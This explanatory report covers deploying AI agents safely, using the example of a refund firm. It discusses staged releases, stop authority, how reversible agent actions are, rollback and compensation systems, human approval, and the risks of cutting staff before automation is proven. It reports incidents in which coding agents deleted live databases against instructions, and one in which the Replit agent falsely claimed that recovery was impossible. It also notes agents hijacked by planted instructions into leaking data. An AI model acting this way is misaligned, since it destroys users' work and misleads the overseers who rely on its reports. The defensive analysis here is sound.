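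The firm needs to compare each new version with its predecessor and with either the clerks or the first version it approved. If an update can pass the gate with an error rate half a percentage point higher than the last version's, ten updates can raise the rate from 2% to 7% without any of them failing.

### How do AI developers stage access to their models?

AI developers also release some of their models in stages. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, so that it and its partners could study the risks between releases, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In August, OpenAI said that its partners' findings or misuse of the model could change its plan to release the largest version. It released that version in November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledging that it couldn't be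 aware of every threat.

OpenAI could pause between model sizes, but it couldn't take back a model it had released, because anyone could keep a copy. A developer can also lose control of the next stage. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service, but the model itself leaked 12 days later.

Anthropic has staged access by restricting who can use a model and for what. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company first limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations because of the model's hacking abilities, then released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, less than three months later. By then, the restricted programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The current Claude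 Mythos 5.2 is still open only to vetted organisations, while the same underlying model is generally available with more safeguards as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Unlike GPT-2, these models run as a service that can be switched off. Shortly after the June launch, the US government ordered all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval. If the refund firm's agent had depended on Fable 5, the firm would have had to switch to another model or hand the work to its clerks at short notice, however well the agent had been performing.

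### Who should have the authority to stop?

A developer that stages its own release normally decides who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board", partly because outside auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they reported unflattering results. The refund firm would have a similar problem if its auditors worked for the manager running the rollout.

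The team that runs the agent should be able to stop it, since the team will often see a fault first. But others should have that authority too if the team's bonus depends on reaching full use by December. Even an honest team can get a bad agent through a good gate by trying repeatedly. An agent with a 3% error rate has about a 3% chance of passing the audit of 1,000 claims. If the team makes small changes that don't affect accuracy and repeats the audit with new claims each time, the agent has more than a one in four chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

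The firm could give its head of complaints, who has to deal with the errors, independent authority to stop the agent. But someone in that job may stop it too readily. A needless stop loses only €1,800 a week in labour savings at a 5% share, but €36,000 a week at full share. The larger loss is three times the €12,000 a week that the firm loses, after labour savings, by leaving an agent with a 10% error rate running.

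The head of complaints should therefore have milder options too, such as freezing the agent's share or returning one type of claim to the clerks. Written triggers should still stop the agent automatically, because it settles claims at night and at weekends, when there may be nobody watching. The firm should restart it only after a new audit, and only if the head of complaints agrees.

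## What can be undone after an AI agent has acted?

An organisation can fully undo an AI agent's action only if it saved the earlier state, can restore that state itself, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. It can offset some other actions at a cost, for example by recovering a wrong payment. It can't take back personal data the agent has emailed to a stranger.

### Classes of action

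In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study how well an agent can adapt when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. They sort actions into four classes. "Idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, so an agent that creates a file can delete it. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable result. For example, an agent that has booked a ticket can cancel it for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, are impossible or far too expensive to compensate for.

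Zhai and colleagues conclude that reversibility limits an agent's flexibility, however well it plans. They measure this limit with a ratio:

ρ = tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse ÷ all the agent's tools

If six of the refund agent's eight tools meet this test (all but paying and emailing), ρ is 0.75. According to the paper, at least a quarter of the agent's steps should then be hard or impossible to undo. This assumes that the agent uses all its tools equally often. If it takes 20 steps per claim, including one payment and one email, the share is 10%.

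Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest a default rule for each:

| Class | Test | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
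| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit permission |

Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. But Waghmare and Sufi call any message intended for outsiders irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because people may already have read it.

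They also treat payments differently. Zhai and colleagues classify a settled payment as irreversible. Under Waghmare and Sufi's tests, it could be compensable if the firm knows how to get the money back and what that will cost, or hard to recover if the customer has to cooperate.

The papers differ partly because they have different purposes. An agent adapting to new instructions may only need a result that the user will accept. An organisation deciding what an agent may do alone also has to consider what a stranger has already learned, so Waghmare and Sufi's approach suits the refund firm better.

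### What should a label record?

The class of an action can change with time and circumstances, so a useful label also records who can put a mistake right, by when, at what cost, and what outsiders already know. For the refund agent, the labels might be:

| Step | Class | Who can put it right | By when | Cost | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a private note | No effect | Nobody needs to | No limit | None | Nothing |
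| Editing a claim record | Restorable | The agent, from a saved version | Before anyone acts on the record | Almost none | Nothing |
| Paying money out | Hard to recover | A clerk, if the customer cooperates | Before the customer spends it | Clerk's time and any money not returned | The customer has seen the payment |
| Emailing personal data to the wrong person | Irreversible | Nobody, though a clerk can warn the customer | Too late once sent | Harm to the customer | The recipient has the data |

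Compensation can cost more than it recovers. Suppose asking for a wrong payment back costs €4 in clerk time and 60% of customers return the money. On a €100 payment, the firm expects to recover €60, so its average loss is €44 instead of €100. On a €5 payment, it expects to recover only €3, so asking isn't worth the €4.

People can also disagree about labels. Sufi reviewed 150 tools with AI assistance and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. Sufi mostly approved ratings that the AI had proposed, so this wasn't an independent check, but it suggests that a tool's name and description often aren't enough to determine its label.

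Even when a closed browser tab can be reopened, whether its unsaved text comes back depends on the browser and the type of text box. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The refund firm should therefore test recovery on its own systems before it labels a step restorable.

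### When reversible steps become irreversible

Suppose the refund agent wrongly records that a customer has returned a coat. For the first few minutes, the firm can restore the record exactly. Then the stock system offers the coat for sale, another customer buys it, and an employee cancels an order for more coats because there seem to be enough. The firm could have reversed each step at the time. But if the supplier has since sold out, the firm can correct the record and still have no coat for the customer who paid for one.

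Restoring the earlier state can even make matters worse. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, and someone later changed another paragraph. In all four test files, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later work. A merge that compared the saved, edited and current versions removed only the agent's edit. When both changes were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

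A database test had a similar result. Deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had later added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have passed.

The refund firm can reduce this risk by restoring the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this preserved later changes to other rows. When someone had later changed the same row as the agent, it left the new value in place. The firm would send these conflicts to a clerk.

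Steps that are harmless on their own can also combine to disclose information. Reading a customer's file and opening a web page each change nothing, but an agent that does both could send out the customer's data by including it in the web address. Waghmare and Sufi's safeguard therefore treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

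They applied this rule to recordings of agents that had followed instructions planted by attackers. It flagged the harmful action in all 29 cases where they could identify one. A simpler rule that only separated reading from writing flagged 18 of them. The first rule caught the other 11 only because it treated web visits as possible leaks.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score a planned sequence by its least reversible step:

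score of the sequence = lowest score of any step

If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0, the sequence scores 0. This prevents several harmless steps from hiding one that is known to be irreversible. But POLAR calculates the score before the agent acts, so it would miss the problem with the coat, which arises only when other people rely on the record.

### How does compensation work?

Compensation for AI agents builds on an idea from databases. A database normally treats a transaction as a unit that either finishes or leaves no trace, but this can severely slow other work when a transaction takes a long time. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which splits a long transaction into short steps and pairs each with an offsetting step, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, explain. If the third step fails, the system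 runs the offsets for the first two in reverse order:

T₁ → T₂ → T₃ fails → C₂ → C₁

Each step takes effect immediately, so other people can act on its result before the offsetting action reverses it.

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a programmer can't easily write the whole recovery sequence in advance. Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, instead records every call the agent makes to a tool, with its inputs and result. For each tool, it searches the developer's settings and then the tool's description for an action that offsets the tool's effect. If neither lists one, RAC uses a language model to suggest one.

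Suppose a customer wants to exchange a damaged lamp for a more expensive one. The refund agent reserves the new lamp and books a courier, but the customer's card is declined. If the fault seems temporary, RAC retries the payment. Otherwise, or if the retry fails, it looks for another tool that could take the payment. If nothing works, RAC goes back through its log, cancels the courier using the booking number recorded there, and then releases the lamp. It then tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent doesn't promise the customer a delivery.

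The order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If RAC released the lamp first, the shop could sell it while a courier was still on the way to collect it.

In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, one at a time. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, while ordinary agents failed every time, even when given instructions on how to recover. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to show that the stronger model was worse. RAC relied on a language model to find the offsets, so it might do better with pairs that a developer had checked.

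RAC starts a recovery when a call fails or when a check written by the user finds a problem. If the refund agent pays €400 on a €40 claim, the bank accepts the payment and reports no error, so RAC would do nothing unless the firm had written a check for it. Compensation of this kind therefore suits interrupted tasks better than wrong decisions, which cause most of the refund firm's losses.

### What if a tool has no known offset?

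If RAC can't find an offset for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text. There is no "unprint" command, and stopping with an error whenever an agent had printed something would interfere with ordinary work.

But the most dangerous tools may have no offset either. Suppose the refund agent emails a customer's bank details to the wrong person and then fails at the next step. No tool can unsend the email, so RAC would skip it as it does the print command. The rollback could finish without an error, and nobody would know to warn the customer.

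Waghmare and Sufi instead treat any unrecognised call as irreversible. This is safer, but an agent would need permission to run an unlabelled print command.

A firm can avoid both problems by recording "has no effect" separately from "has no offset". RAC could then skip the print command but alert a clerk about the email. The refund agent has only eight tools, so the firm could label them by hand and treat any new tool as irreversible until someone had checked it. Perera and colleagues leave a solution to future work, but suggest letting users decide or asking a language model whether a tool has side effects. A language model would be a weak safeguard here because it could overlook the same side effect it had failed to find an offset for.

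### How many agent systems can undo their effects?

Few published systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 27 (about 6%) included a rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

Some of the 27 systems can only correct their own memory or back out of an unfinished task, so fewer than 27 can undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded, or what it cost, after an agent's stored information had been corrupted.

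The figure of 27 is approximate. When two people labelled a sample separately, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The survey covers research papers, so it may miss recovery tools that companies have built. Even if the count were far off, rollback would still be much less studied than retrieval.

Restoring an agent's memory can also create new mistakes. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer €80 and crashes before recording the payment. If the firm restarts it from an earlier saved state, the claim will still appear unpaid and the agent will pay it again.

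Payment software often prevents this by giving each request an identifier, so that the bank can ignore a repeat. But Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may write a slightly different request after a restart, which then counts as new. As a remedy, they describe a system that records irreversible effects and reuses the recorded result instead of repeating the action. The refund firm could also limit its payment system to one payment per claim number, whatever the agent requests.

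### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told it not to change anything without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. According to a description of the feature quoted by The Stack, a rollback covered "any database changes". If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

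The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reported. This explanation deserves no more trust than the agent's statement about the rollback. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason is true.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Neither Fortune nor The Register reports whether every record was restored. To check, someone would have had to compare the records' contents with another source rather than just count them, because the agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

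Masad said Replit had begun separating test databases from live ones automatically. This separation would have helped more than a firmer instruction, since the agent had already ignored one.

Backups don't help if the agent can delete them too. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, used a single call to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

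The cloud provider, Railway, had separate disaster backups. Its chief executive said it restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting PocketOS's founder, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS needed someone at Railway to restore the data, so a label should identify who can fix a mistake.

Separate copies also saved the work of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Baude recovered them because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

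Other cases may end worse. An agent reportedly deleted a finished television season from a production server, so the show could not air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

### Delay, quarantine and spending limits

The simplest precaution is to leave irreversible steps until last. If the refund agent checks the order, the stock and the customer's address before it pays, a failed check leaves no payment to recover. Zhai and colleagues recommend both this and redesigning tools so that their effects are easier to reverse.

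Delaying an irreversible action gives a firm time to cancel it. The refund firm could hold each payment for 24 hours while its software looks for duplicates and for amounts larger than the original order. If these checks catch 30% of wrong payments, the firm avoids those losses. The delay does little good without checks, and customers still have to wait for their refunds.

Quarantine applies the same idea to deletion. The agent can mark a record as deleted and hide it, but the system keeps the record for a fixed period before erasing it. Railway already had a delayed delete, but the PocketOS agent used an older route into the system that lacked it. Railway later applied its 48-hour delay more widely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The refund firm should also prevent the agent from emptying the quarantine.

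Spending limits make the total loss predictable. During the canary, the refund agent settles about 70 claims a day, each for less than €50. If the average payment is €30, it pays out about €2,100 a day. If a fault made it send 2,000 payments of €50 overnight, the firm would pay out €100,000, even with a limit on each payment. A daily limit of €3,000 would cap the loss at that amount and rarely interfere with normal work.

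### Will people approve everything?

Even with these precautions, some actions cannot be undone, and a firm can require a person to approve those. The main objection is that people who receive many requests will start to approve them without looking. The support workers at Alibaba may have been doing something similar when they sent a growing share of AI suggestions unedited.

Approval requests can accumulate quickly. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent, and the rules would have produced 1,904 requests. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have needed no approvals. The recordings came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they can't show how carefully people would have read the requests.

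Asking less often can miss more of the dangerous actions. A rule limited to severe actions cut the requests to 1,087, but it flagged only 9 of the 29 harmful actions in the attacked runs, while the full rules flagged all 29.

Blocking actions automatically doesn't solve the problem either. When Kang and colleagues blocked every call that scored below a threshold, average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of AI model and type of work. One model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. These scores measure completed work, not prevented harm, but an agent that completes about half as much work may not be worth using.

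The best way to meet the objection is to use delays and limits wherever they work, and require approval only for irreversible actions that could do serious harm. Suppose 8,000 of the refund firm's 10,000 weekly claims lead to a payment. Spending a minute on approving each one would take 133 hours a week, more than three clerks' full-time work. If only 200 unusual actions needed approval, a clerk could spend five minutes on each and finish in 17 hours.

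The firm can't identify those 200 by reversibility alone. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, every email to a customer is irreversible, so the firm would need approval for thousands of routine letters. Waghmare and Sufi themselves say that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of severity. The firm could let the agent send standard letters to the address on file, but require approval before it sends personal data to a new address. The firm would then accept some small mistakes that it can't undo.

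Who gives the approval also matters. POLAR includes an untested option that asks the user to confirm a risky action. At the refund firm, however, the user is often the customer, and a customer making a false claim would confirm the payment.

Faye (2026) points out in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* that approval can't replace a recovery plan, because people also approve mistakes. The clerk should see the original claim and the order record, not just the agent's summary, which could be as wrong as the Replit agent's account of the rollback. The firm can keep planting wrong requests to check whether clerks catch them. If clerks miss too many, the firm should send them fewer requests or stop the agent from taking those actions.

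## Why does cutting staff first make failures harder to find?

The people who do a job are often the first to notice when a machine does it badly. In *layoff-first automation*, an employer cuts these staff before it knows how well the machine works, so it will see fewer failures even if the machine makes just as many. The cut can look like a success for months because the saving on wages is certain and many of the errors go unnoticed.

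There is only limited evidence from real companies for this argument. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Ford and Klarna all kept or added people after relying too much on automation, but only the bank clearly tried to cut jobs because it was mistaken about what automation had achieved. Surveys of regret and rehiring don't measure how often automation fails.

### What an employer loses with its staff

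At the refund firm, clerks find errors without anyone asking them to. A clerk answering a customer's question about one parcel may see that the agent wrongly refused a claim for another. If a clerk notices within a day that the agent paid the wrong person, the firm may still be able to stop the payment, which is much harder six weeks later.

The clerks who still settle claims are also the comparison group for the agent. Once they are gone, the firm can only compare the agent with last year's clerks, who worked with different products and rules.

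The firm also loses *verification capacity*, its ability to tell whether work is correct without relying on the automated system. That ability depends partly on unwritten knowledge. Suppose the clerks know that one courier often marks parcels as delivered a day early, so they believe a customer who says such a parcel hasn't arrived. The agent has only the written rules, so it refuses the claim. An outside auditor using the same rules would agree with the refusal and record no error.

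Suppose the agent settles all 10,000 claims a week and gets 1,000 wrong. Customers report 100 of these errors, and the 40 clerks, who have stayed on to answer customers' questions, notice another 300. Acting quickly on an error that a clerk notices cuts its cost from €60 to €30. The firm then cuts 36 clerks, and the remaining four notice only 30 errors a week.

| Each week | With 40 clerks | With 4 clerks |
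|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent makes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors customers report | 100 | 100 |
| Errors clerks notice | 300 | 30 |
| Observed error rate | 4% | 1.3% |
| True cost of errors | €51,000 | €59,100 |

The staff cut leaves the error rate unchanged but makes it less likely that anyone will notice an error. A manager can now report that known errors have fallen by two-thirds. By the firm's count, wages, the agent and known errors cost €14,900 a week, compared with €52,000 when the clerks settled everything. The weekly cost is actually €67,100 once unnoticed errors are included.

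### When the argument fails

The argument assumes that staff notice errors nobody else would report, and that managers judge the system by the errors they hear about. It doesn't hold for errors that the people affected always report. An employee whose salary doesn't arrive will complain the same day, however few people work in payroll. But the same payroll system might also overpay someone by €50, and that employee may keep quiet.

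The argument also fails when the firm has independent audits. A random full audit of 1,000 claims would find about 100 errors whether the firm employed 40 clerks or four, as long as the auditors knew what a correct settlement looked like.

Auditing doesn't take many people, either. A firm that cut 90% of its clerks could still measure its agent properly if it reserved the remaining four for that work. A clerk settles 250 claims a week, and auditing a claim takes twice as long as settling one, so a full-time auditor can check 125. Two clerks could audit 1,000 claims in four weeks while the other two settled the 5% of claims that form the comparison group. But unless somebody protects their time, the four will probably spend their days dealing with angry customers. They would also be too few to take the work back from the agent if the audit went badly.

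Cutting staff can even make failures easier to see. Clerks who quietly correct the agent's mistakes before customers notice make the agent look better than it is. When those clerks leave, the mistakes reach customers, complaints rise, and the firm can see that it had overrated the agent.

The argument that cutting staff first makes failures harder to find applies mainly to wrong results that look right, such as a polite letter refusing a refund the firm owes. Some failures are obvious anyway. If too few people are left to answer the phone, queues grow within days.

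### Why would a company cut first?

Even careful companies can have reasons to cut staff early. Al Habtoor Research Centre argues in *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026) that capital markets rewarded visible headcount cuts, while the costs surfaced quarters later in warranty claims, recalls and lost customers. Managers can also be under orders to save money. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), Tori Paulman of the research company Gartner said more than half of its enterprise clients had received a savings target to meet through AI.

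A savings target encourages a company to decide how many jobs to cut before it knows what the work requires. Another Gartner analyst, Caitlyn McDonough, said many organisations decide in this order (Tilo, 2026, *AI rebounding will cost more*).

TechIntelPro's *Orgvue Research* (2026) reports that a minority (23%) of employers in a US survey who had made layoffs said they had relied on broad assumptions about AI instead of analysing particular roles. Orgvue, which commissioned the survey, has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software for analysing roles.

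### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot that sorted customer calls. The bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, People Matters reported.

Even if that figure of 2,000 calls a week was right, it was a weak reason to cut 45 roles. It comes to about nine calls per role each working day, which would fill a full-time job only if each call took about 50 minutes. Some of the roles may have been part-time, though, and the bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later.

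Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising. According to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls. The union said the bank had refused to be open about call volumes, and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week from staff while customers made 3,000 more, employees would still have had 1,000 extra calls to answer. A bank that counted only the calls the bot took would have missed the increase in demand.

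The bank backed down within weeks, and on 21 August Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that it would keep the 45 roles after a three-week review. The bank told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for several months.

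A union has an interest in showing that its members' jobs are necessary, but the bank's own admission supports the main point. The staff noticed the problem and could also fix it because they were still employed, so the bank didn't have to recruit or train anyone. It apologised and let the staff choose between staying in their roles, moving to another job at the bank, or leaving with a payment.

The failure was also easy to find. The 45 roles were less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre jobs, and staff noticed the extra calls as soon as they came in. If the bot had instead given callers wrong information, staff would have heard only from those who realised it and rang back.

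The dispute gave staff time to object before they left, and a consultation period can do the same. According to The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, a revised European directive will require employers to consult before making such cuts, with financial penalties for those that don't.

### Ford

Ford took years to repair a similar misjudgement. In June 2026, executives told reporters that the company had added about 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had mistakenly thought it would be enough to introduce AI and feed it design requirements (SmarterArticles, *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You*, 2026). He also said Ford had paid too little attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers (Rogelberg, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, 2026).

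Only some of the 350 engineers were rehires, although the SmarterArticles title suggests that Ford fired them because of AI and then rehired them. The article itself says that Ford hired, promoted or brought back the 350, and Rogelberg reports that some came from suppliers. Ford also didn't say that the former employees had lost their jobs because of AI, and engineers leave for other reasons, such as retirement. Hong (2026), in *'AI rebounding'*, dates the hiring and promotions to June, but that is when Ford discussed the engineers publicly.

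Ford's case is therefore weak evidence about layoffs, but it shows why verification capacity matters. Design requirements can't include everything that experienced engineers know. For example, they might specify how much heat a hose must withstand, but not that hoses routed past a certain bracket tend to wear through after three winters. An automated check against those requirements would pass a design that routes a hose past that bracket.

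The engineers, whom Ford calls "internal auditors", now run compulsory weekly design reviews to look for possible failures before a part reaches the factory. They also train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that work badly.

The failures they look for are slow to appear and expensive. Rogelberg reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In July 2025 the company set a record for the most recalls by a carmaker in a single year. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, called warranty and recall costs a lagging measure and couldn't give a date when recalls would start to fall.

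Ford has shown early signs of improvement. It rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of initial quality, although a survey of new cars can't show which parts will fail years later. Chief executive Jim Farley said Ford was already saving "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars on warranties and recalls.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the engineers. Ford was also using an AI vision system with more than 1,000 cameras at 33 plants, and it credits the combination of AI and experienced staff. As with Dollar General's shrink, Ford changed several things at once and had no comparison group.

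The bank reversed its decision in weeks, while Ford spent three years adding engineers. This is partly because overtime shows up on the next week's rota, but a badly designed part can pass inspection and fail in a customer's car years later. By then, the people who might have spotted the flaw in the drawing may have left the company.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most commonly cited example of a company that replaced people with AI and then changed its mind. Its headcount fell from 5,500 to 3,400 while it declared that AI could do all the jobs people do, according to Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026). Those headcounts cover the whole company, so they don't show how many customer service workers the AI replaced.

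Hong, citing Bloomberg, reports that Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again after relying heavily on chatbots, and that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski acknowledged the company had gone too far.

Klarna's statement to Fortune describes only a partial return to human staff. A spokesperson said the company needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases" and had begun directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people to find out where they could help customers most. The statement doesn't suggest that Klarna gave up its AI system or refilled most of the jobs.

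Careerminds writes that customer satisfaction fell sharply and complaints mounted before Klarna changed course. If so, customers noticed problems the company had missed. Klarna's statement includes no error rates or satisfaction scores, so it doesn't show whether the AI did the work badly in general or only in complex cases. If only the complex cases went wrong, Klarna cut too many staff but was right to automate the rest.

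### What do the surveys measure?

Many articles on AI layoffs rely on a few surveys, mostly by companies that sell services to employers. Besides Careerminds's, the main ones are Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), a survey cited in Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*, and one published in October 2026 by the talent-assessment company SHL.

| Survey | Who answered | Main result | What the sponsor sells |
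|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR staff who had made layoffs in the past year | 35.6% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had refilled more than half the roles | Help for laid-off staff, and workforce-planning software |
| Orgvue, February to March 2025 | 1,163 senior leaders in several countries | 39% had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions | Workforce-planning software |
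| Robert Half, 2026 | More than 2,000 hiring managers | About three in ten had cut roles after adopting AI and later restored them | Recruitment and temporary staff |
| SHL, June to July 2026 | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back | Tests of employees' abilities |

Each sponsor benefits if employers think they have cut the wrong people. That interest can affect the questions and the headlines, though it doesn't make the answers false. Careerminds, for instance, announces that 75% of organisations found AI redundancies cost more than they saved. In its own results, 30.9% lost money, 42.4% broke even and 26.7% came out ahead. It also reports that nine in ten would do things differently, but about half of all respondents wanted only selective changes, such as choosing different roles to cut.

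The Careerminds survey misses slow reversals because it included only people who had made layoffs in the past 12 months, hardly any of whom could have waited longer than a year to rehire. This weakens Careerminds' claim that employers recognised their mistake quickly, which it supports with the finding that only 2.1% of organisations took more than a year.

Robert Half's figure is hard to interpret because it isn't clear which group it covers. The company's page refers to "3 in 10 employers", which could mean all employers. Hong gives 32% and applies it only to hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI. If half of all employers had done so, for instance, 32% of that half would be 16% of all employers.

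SHL's figures are the hardest to believe. In the American half of the sample, 19.1% said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them to return. More than 150 million people work in the US, so this would be nearly 29 million people. According to official figures cited by Gallup, US employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people for any reason in March 2026. At that rate, 29 million layoffs would take 15 months, even if AI were the reason for every one.

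Employers report far fewer AI layoffs. They cited AI in 121,401 job cuts announced between January and October 2026 and 54,836 in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. These counts leave out unannounced cuts and cuts that employers blamed on something else, but those seem unlikely to add up to tens of millions. Many of SHL's respondents probably meant something milder, such as AI taking over some of their duties, or answered carelessly.

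The headline on Hong's article also misstates the finding. It reports that nearly 20% of US workers *replaced by AI* are being asked back, but SHL's 19.1% is a share of all its American respondents. SHL also surveyed only employed people, which leaves out anyone who lost a job to AI and hasn't found another. The survey therefore can't show what share of replaced workers get their jobs back.

### Forecasts reported as findings

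Some of the most quoted figures are forecasts. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts that employers will quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower pay. Gartner expects 30% of employees replaced by AI to be rehired by 2029. It also expects half of companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI to rehire by 2027, according to Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire*. Gartner's two forecasts can't be compared directly because the first counts employees and the second counts companies, so a company that cuts 100 people and rehires one could count fully towards the second.

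Forrester also reports that 55% of companies that cut staff in favour of automation regretted it. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* repeats the figure without giving the sample size or the survey question. Orgvue's figure is also 55%, so the two may come from the same survey, in which case articles that cite both count one result twice.

Orgvue also asked a narrower question than whether respondents regretted the cuts. Its respondents admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. Someone who thinks the company let the wrong programmer go could give that answer and still think the cuts were worthwhile.

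### Why rehiring doesn't measure failure

A company can rehire even if its AI works well. When Robert Half asked hiring managers why they had restored positions, 39% cited increased business demand and 40% said the jobs needed knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace. In Canada, the most common reasons were higher demand and the need for more human oversight, at 38% each, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Respondents could evidently give several reasons, so the figures don't measure how many rehired only because AI had failed.

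AI may not have caused the layoffs. Gartner (2026) reports that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 resulted from AI making employees more productive. In Orgvue's September 2025 survey of 300 US HR managers, economic conditions accounted for 43% of workforce reductions and company restructuring for 31%. If a company cuts staff to save money in a bad year, blames AI for the cuts, and rehires in a better year, the rehiring is not evidence about how well the AI worked.

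A system can also fail without the company noticing, and the company then has no reason to regret the cut or rehire anyone. Cutting staff first makes undetected failure more likely, so rehiring rates can understate failure as well as overstate it.

Suppose a survey covers 100 companies that cut staff because of AI, and 12 of them later rehired because business had grown. If the AI failed at another 20, and all 20 noticed and rehired, the rehiring rate would be 32%. The rate would be the same if the AI failed at another 40 and only half of them noticed and rehired. A 32% rehiring rate is therefore consistent with a failure rate of either 20% or 40%.

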